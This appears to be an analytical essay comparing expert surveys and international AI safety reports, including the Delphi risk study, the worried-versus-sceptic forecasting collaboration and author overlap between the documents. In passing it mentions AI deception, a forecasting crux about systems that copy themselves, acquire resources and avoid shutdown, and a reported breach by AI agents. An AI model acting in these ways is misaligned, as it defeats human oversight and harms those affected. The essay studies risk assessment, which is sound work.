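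Experts assessed whichever of 24 AI risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no new measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at cyberattacks, had the highest average, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, that figure fell to 12%.

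Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5%, with a range of 16.9 to 26.4%. The range describes only the uncertainty about the average, though an official might think that most experts' estimates lie within it. Individual experts' estimates differed far more, and Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophe.

They don't report how far opinion moved between rounds, though they have made their data public. Later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing them. Some experts responded to the others' comments. One complained that colleagues had overlooked how often users deliberately get AI systems to produce toxic content.

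Saeri and colleagues set a threshold for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. A minimum share also had to match the median exactly, but this share is given as over 60% in the methods section and over 50% in the supplement. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this gap, since experts who wanted to give a rating above the top one had to choose the top one instead.

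The experts' comments help explain their disagreements. One expert wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, arguing that if knife makers took most of the blame for knife crime, they would end up making only blunt knives. Another thought the "upstream" companies should bear most of the responsibility, as social media platforms should for misinformation. Better data could show who is exposed to a risk, but data alone can't settle who should be responsible, so these two experts could agree on every fact and still give different ratings.

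Some versions of the method don't aim for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a "Policy Delphi" in which 29 European specialists answered questions about AI governance in 2024. The first of its two rounds was meant to find the issues that divided them most. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again, but they don't have to change their answers. These designs still let experts exchange reasons, but put less pressure on anyone with an unusual view.

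### Worried and unworried forecasters

People who disagree may discuss their reasons at length and still change their views very little. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

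The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all specialists in the subject. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The two groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophe both if a given event happened and if it didn't. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 1% if it did. To be consistent, the sceptic must lower the estimate to about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. The data set in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*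 lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so readers can examine individual differences.

One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the groups expected even a top crux to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

Neither of the two groups that disagreed about how dangerous AI will be changed its mind much, according to a summary of Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). They disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about the long-term future of AI and different views on the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a powerful new technology is dangerous until its makers show otherwise will read the same evidence differently from someone who expects strong evidence for any prediction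 of catastrophe.

The groups were much closer on the broader question of how likely humanity is to suffer severe harm over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and how bad it would be.

The study followed a larger tournament in 2022 that also compared superforecasters with specialists. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to that tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

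That is a good reason to trust superforecasters less on AI, but it doesn't show that the worried group was right about catastrophe. The specialists had also expected too little progress, and someone can expect rapid progress and still think humans will stay in control. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was closer to the evidence the sceptics had wanted, a dangerous capability demonstrated in the real world, but the follow-up came too early to cover it.

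### An average nobody holds

Suppose the organisers had published only the average forecast for all 22 people. For simplicity, assume that the 11 worried participants each answered 20% and the 11 sceptics each answered 0.1%. The average would be about 10%, which nobody in the room would believe, since it is half the worried group's forecast and about 100 times the sceptics' forecast.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on which group is larger:

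| Worried (20%) | Sceptical (0.1%) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 12 people | 9% | 0.1% |
| 11 people | 11 people | 10% | 10% |
| 12 people | 10 people | 11% | 20% |

If the organisers replaced two sceptics with two worried people, the average would rise from 9% to 11%, but the median would rise from 0.1% to 20%. An official who saw only a median expert estimate of 20% could not know that almost half of those asked considered the danger negligible. Reporting a separate median for each group would show the split in a single line.

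### Who answers, and what the question means

Results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. When AI researchers in general answered an open question about their greatest worry, 3% prioritised existential risks. The figures can't be compared directly because the questions differ. Still, a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of expert opinion.

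Low response rates make this worse, since people who worry about a risk may be more willing to spend an hour answering questions about it. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the people they invited, and 20% of those people completed the survey. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the sample, and only two experts were from Africa. The UN panel's 40 members are a much smaller but more international group.

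Definitions can also change an estimate greatly. Saeri and colleagues point out that participants in forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35%. But one of those tournaments required about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, whereas the Delphi study required only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion but killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in that tournament. The phrase "pragmatic mitigations" was also vague, and experts may have imagined quite different policies.

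A single misunderstanding can affect a small group's results. Only seven experts gave estimates for every task in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and the organisers had to remove data from two who had misread the question. They discovered the mistake by talking to the participants afterwards, which the organisers of an anonymous online survey can't easily do.

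Survey results also become outdated quickly. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that its survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the Hugging Face incident. Some of the 111 respondents might have answered differently a week later.

Ratings alone don't show why people hold their views, either. Critics may give a research area two out of five because they think it useless, too expensive or already well funded. Each objection needs a different response, so a good report gives the arguments. Saeri and colleagues come closer to this than most survey teams by publishing some of the experts' comments, although readers have to judge which arguments are sound.

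### Use in intergovernmental documents

Intergovernmental documents have made some use of expert surveys but little use of the disagreement they measure. The 2024 interim safety report, for example, cited a large survey of AI researchers but left out how widely their risk estimates varied. The IAPS ranking may be among the unnamed research agendas that the 2026 Singapore text drew on, but Casper and Mindermann don't mention a survey in their account of the process.

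The IAPS ranking has had a clearer role in American policy advice. IAPS cited it when recommending goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in a memo on the same subject that recent research had revealed "substantial expert consensus" on priorities. If that refers to the IAPS survey, the phrase is fair for detecting hidden capabilities but not for verifiable architectures, where eight of the twelve raters split between opposite ends of the tractability scale.

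## How the procedures compare and what each leaves out

The climate panel and the five kinds of AI document differ most in who controls the text at each stage.

| | Who picks the authors | Who may change the text | Who has the last word | What counts as consensus | How dissent is recorded | Are drafts and comments public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Elected bureau, mostly from nominations | Authors; governments, in the summary | Governments, on each line of the summary | Nobody objects | On request, usually in the minutes | Yes, once the report is final |
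| Safety report | Chair | Writers | Chair | Undefined; the chair decides if the panel can't agree | Named notes (two in 2024, none since) | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Not stated; presumably the organisers | Writing coordinators, after comments | Not stated | "Broad consensus", undefined | One general sentence, in 2026 | No |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Panel members | Panel members | "Broad consensus", no threshold | General disclaimer | No |
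| Summit declarations | Host government | Delegations | Each government, by endorsing or declining | No endorsing government objects | A missing signature | No, apart from leaks and EU papers |
| Institutes' joint documents | Member institutes | Member institutes | Not stated | Undefined | An institute's own chapter, in test reports | No, apart from an American draft guide |

An AI body could publish its drafts and the comments on them without giving governments a vote, since the climate panel publishes experts' comments as well as governments'. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended part of this. Working groups would have released their reports as preliminary drafts and made them final after consulting a committee of experts. The resolution that set up the UN panel has no such rule.

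The Singapore Consensus and the institutes' joint documents have no published rule on who makes the final decisions about content, so an outsider who notices a missing topic can't tell who decided to leave it out.

### Where governments approve the wording

If every government can object to every line, a document probably loses the most content at the approval session. The 2014 climate summary fits this. Governments deleted figures from the draft in Berlin, and those figures are still in the full report.

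Summit declarations fit this pattern less well. The Paris and New Delhi texts were nearly final more than a week before the leaders met, so most of the safety content had already been left out, either because the host chose other subjects or because negotiators dropped it in the first rounds of bargaining. In the last stage at Paris, the declaration lost two important signatures but hardly any text.

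The safety institutes are also government bodies, yet each could publish its objections in the test reports under its own name. The joint findings, which presumably needed general agreement, are milder. Requiring everyone to accept the same wording seems to weaken the text, whether or not the participants work for governments.

### Where a chair decides

A chair who has the final say has already chosen the writers and the subjects, and so rarely needs to delete anything at the end. The safety report's tables of contents support this point about subjects. The interim report by Bengio had sections on 13 risks, whereas the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has eight. The later edition has no section on bias, the AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy or copyright, and adds one on human autonomy. Bengio writes that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation" but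 doesn't say with whom.

The choice of authors is harder to fault. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, was one of the 2026 writers. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who often writes with Kapoor; the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little to productivity; and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe.

However, the well-known sceptics Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun, Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus are not among the writers and advisers of the 2024 or 2026 safety report, on either Singapore list or on the UN panel. They may have been too busy or declined an invitation, which the lists don't show. People at the other end of the argument did take part in Singapore. Tegmark and colleagues' 2025 list of contributors includes Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superhuman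 AI.

The executive summary of the 2026 safety report no longer describes how experts differ over loss of control, although the subject still has its own section. This change happened during drafting and has little to do with the report's scope. A differently chosen team might have made it too.

### Where participants only contribute

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus can leave at any time, so the organisers have good reason to avoid anything that might drive them away. The most disputed subjects would probably be left out first. The omission of AI policy research fits this expectation, as does the lack of a full ranking in either edition.

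Loss of control has its own subsection in both editions, although experts disagree about it more than about almost anything else in the field. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann also made it one of their seven policy areas and called for "clear, operationalizable red lines". Someone who thinks the danger is remote can still agree that researchers should measure it, because listing a topic doesn't commit anyone to an estimate of its probability. Contributors can therefore discuss a disputed subject as long as they don't have to settle contested questions such as which topic to fund first or whether to license a model.

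The UN panel doesn't match any of these expectations. Its 40 members decide together, so neither governments nor the co-chairs have the last word. They published policy judgements on children's access to AI and on a UN platform for talks, which the Singapore organisers would probably have ruled out of scope, but they left out the researchers who think AI progress has reached a plateau. With 40 authors, a few weeks for writing and no notes under members' names, a view that two or three members hold could easily disappear when somebody merges the drafts, though this is only a guess because the panel hasn't published any drafts.

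### The same people

Yoshua Bengio helps to lead all three scientific projects and is the only person named in all of them. The British government chose him for the safety report, while the United Nations says that its panel's members elected their own co-chairs, so no single body gave him all three roles.

The safety report and the Singapore Consensus share the most people. At least 14 have a named role in both 2026 editions:

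- Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang sit on Singapore's steering committee and were the safety report's chair or senior advisers.
- Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Kwan Yee Ng, three of Singapore's seven writing coordinators, wrote for the safety report or advised its chair.
- Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the safety report, and two of its three chapter leads, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, contributed to the Singapore text.
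- The other four reviewed drafts of the safety report or worked in its secretariat.

The UN panel overlaps less, though at least five of its 40 members have worked on the safety report: Bengio; Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee in 2024; Hoda Heidari, who helped write the interim report; and the senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. A sixth member, Leslie Teo, contributed to the 2026 Singapore text. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2024.

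The documents are more closely connected than their lists of names suggest. The United Nations report's references include a 2021 paper by Schölkopf, Bengio and others, as well as the first Key Update to the safety report. The UN report also warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", the term Bengio and colleagues use for having to act before the evidence is in. Both the UN report and the Singapore text cite a 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. Kapoor also helped write the safety report.

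One document can overstate the support for another. Tegmark and colleagues describe the safety report as "backed by 33 governments", a number that seems to include the EU, the OECD and the UN, while Casper and Mindermann put the number at 29. An official who reads the Singapore text might think that 29 governments had endorsed the science it builds on, when their nominees had only given technical feedback.

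### How much three documents are worth

Agreement among several documents is weaker evidence when their errors are related than when they are independent, and how much weaker can be calculated with a standard formula.

Suppose n documents estimate the same quantity, such as the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. Each estimate has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of all n then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n documents are worth:

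m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Three documents with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent documents. The 0.6 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation between these documents. At 0.3 they would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent documents, and at 0.9 to about 1.1.

If a single estimate is typically off by ten percentage points, the average of three independent estimates is typically off by 5.8. If the errors in the three estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by 8.6, hardly better than one document alone. Publishing more reports of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the equivalent number of independent reports, m, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred overlapping reports would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

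It is not a problem if three teams agree because each has correctly read a good study. Their errors are correlated when a misleading study or a shared assumption leads all three wrong in the same direction. This correlation must therefore vary by subject. It is probably high for biological weapons, where both the safety report and the Singapore text rely on developers' accounts of their own tests. It is probably lower for jobs and languages, where the UN panel has many members who worked on neither of the other documents.

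Disagreement between overlapping documents deserves more attention than agreement. For two estimates with standard deviation σ and correlation r, the typical gap is σ√(2(1−r)). This is 1.4σ if the estimates are independent but only 0.9σ at a correlation of 0.6, so a large gap is more surprising between related documents. Biological weapons are a qualitative example. Casper and Mindermann warn that a major attack may be possible within months or years, while the UN panel lists the extent of this risk among its evidence gaps. These statements can both be true, but Bengio helped to lead both projects, so the difference in emphasis is a good sign that the question is still open.

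### The case for overlap

Few people understand frontier AI research and can also explain it to governments. If the UN had barred everyone who worked on the safety report, it would have lost some of the people who knew most about writing such a document. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so ignoring the largest existing synthesis would also have been odd.

Continuity also helps readers. The Singapore text uses the safety report's definition of general-purpose AI and refers to its chapters, so an official can go from a gap in the evidence to research that might fill it. Casper and Mindermann openly call their text an "agenda-focused complement" to the safety report. They don't present it as an independent check, and it would be a mistake to count it as one.

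These are good reasons for sharing writers and definitions, but weaker reasons for having Bengio help lead all three projects, since a project could still draw on his knowledge if he only reviewed it. The UN panel is the best check of the three in this respect, because 34 of its 40 members appear on none of the lists compared here.

Readers can now discover the overlap only by comparing long lists of names. Declarations of interests could make it easier to see. The Umeå researchers, writing in Tech Policy Press, note that the European Medicines Agency keeps members' disclosure forms in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. An AI body that adopted either practice could also list each member's roles in other assessments.

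### Subjects that fall between the documents

None of the three documents has a chapter on military AI. The UN panel's members concluded that their non-military mandate also excludes chemical and biological misuse where it involves the military. They could therefore assess whether AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it might help an army do the same.

Systems built for a single task get little attention. The safety report and the Singapore text are about general-purpose AI, and Casper and Mindermann explicitly leave out self-driving cars. The UN panel also focuses mainly on general-purpose systems, although it discusses some specialised uses, such as screening for breast cancer. A tool that scores loan applications could harm many people and still be outside the scope of the safety report and the Singapore text.

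Officials also can't learn much from these documents about how well AI laws work. The Umeå group complained that the UN panel dwelt on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks instead of building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The complaint is partly fair. The panel cites the AI Act, but it found little evidence on whether governance measures work in practice and listed this among its evidence gaps. Studies of this question would belong in a list of research priorities, but the Singapore text excludes policy research and so can't recommend them.

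The documents leave a similar gap on the environment. Bengio and colleagues left the subject to the UN panel in 2026. Five months later, the panel reported that it could not draw confident conclusions about AI's energy and water use because nobody measures it in a standard way. The 2026 Singapore text has no section on measuring it. The panel's report covers the people who mine the minerals and label the training data in a short paragraph on supply chains, which calls for further investigation.

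Salvaggio objected that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the technology. The same objection applies to the Singapore glossary, which defines artificial intelligence as "non-biological intelligence" and an AI model as a program that is often "automatically created by learning from data". Neither definition mentions the company that collects the data and decides to release the model. This omission matters less because Casper and Mindermann call elsewhere for stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

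Some of these gaps come from the research, since a review can only summarise studies that exist. Oweke argues that industry funding has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. Even a panel with perfect procedures would find fewer studies of data labellers than of coding benchmarks.

### Who is missing

Only one of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 safety report, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, is listed with an organisation based in Asia, and none is listed with one in Africa or Latin America. The senior advisers are a little more varied, with two from universities in Brazil and Chile and two from Tsinghua. All 14 members of Singapore's steering committee work for organisations based in Canada, China, Singapore or the United States, so Europe is also unrepresented there.

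The UN panel is much more representative. Eight of its members are nationals of African countries, and 19 are women. However, its seats are allocated by nationality, and members do not always work in the country they are listed under. For example, the panel lists Heidari under Iran, but the interim safety report gave Heidari's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

The UN panel's wider membership seems to have affected the content of its report. The panel has an Ethiopian member, and the report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The report also names the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT among the world's open models. Russia, which voted for the panel according to Euronews, has a member on it but did not nominate experts to the 2026 safety report. The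 published record doesn't show who suggested either passage, so the connection to membership is only likely.

Adding more African or Russian computer scientists would not broaden the range of professions represented. No trade union or consumer association appears among the safety report's 30 civil society reviewers or on the 2026 Singapore list. One of the 30 reviewers is NASSCOM, which represents India's software companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and the technical community, but mentions nobody who represents workers or users.

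This is easier to defend for the Singapore text, which is a technical agenda, than for the safety report and the UN report, which both assess what AI is doing to jobs. A union might know about changes in working conditions long before an economist publishes a study of them. The UN panel has promised to consult more outside experts, but it has not said whether a union organiser or a data labeller would count as one.
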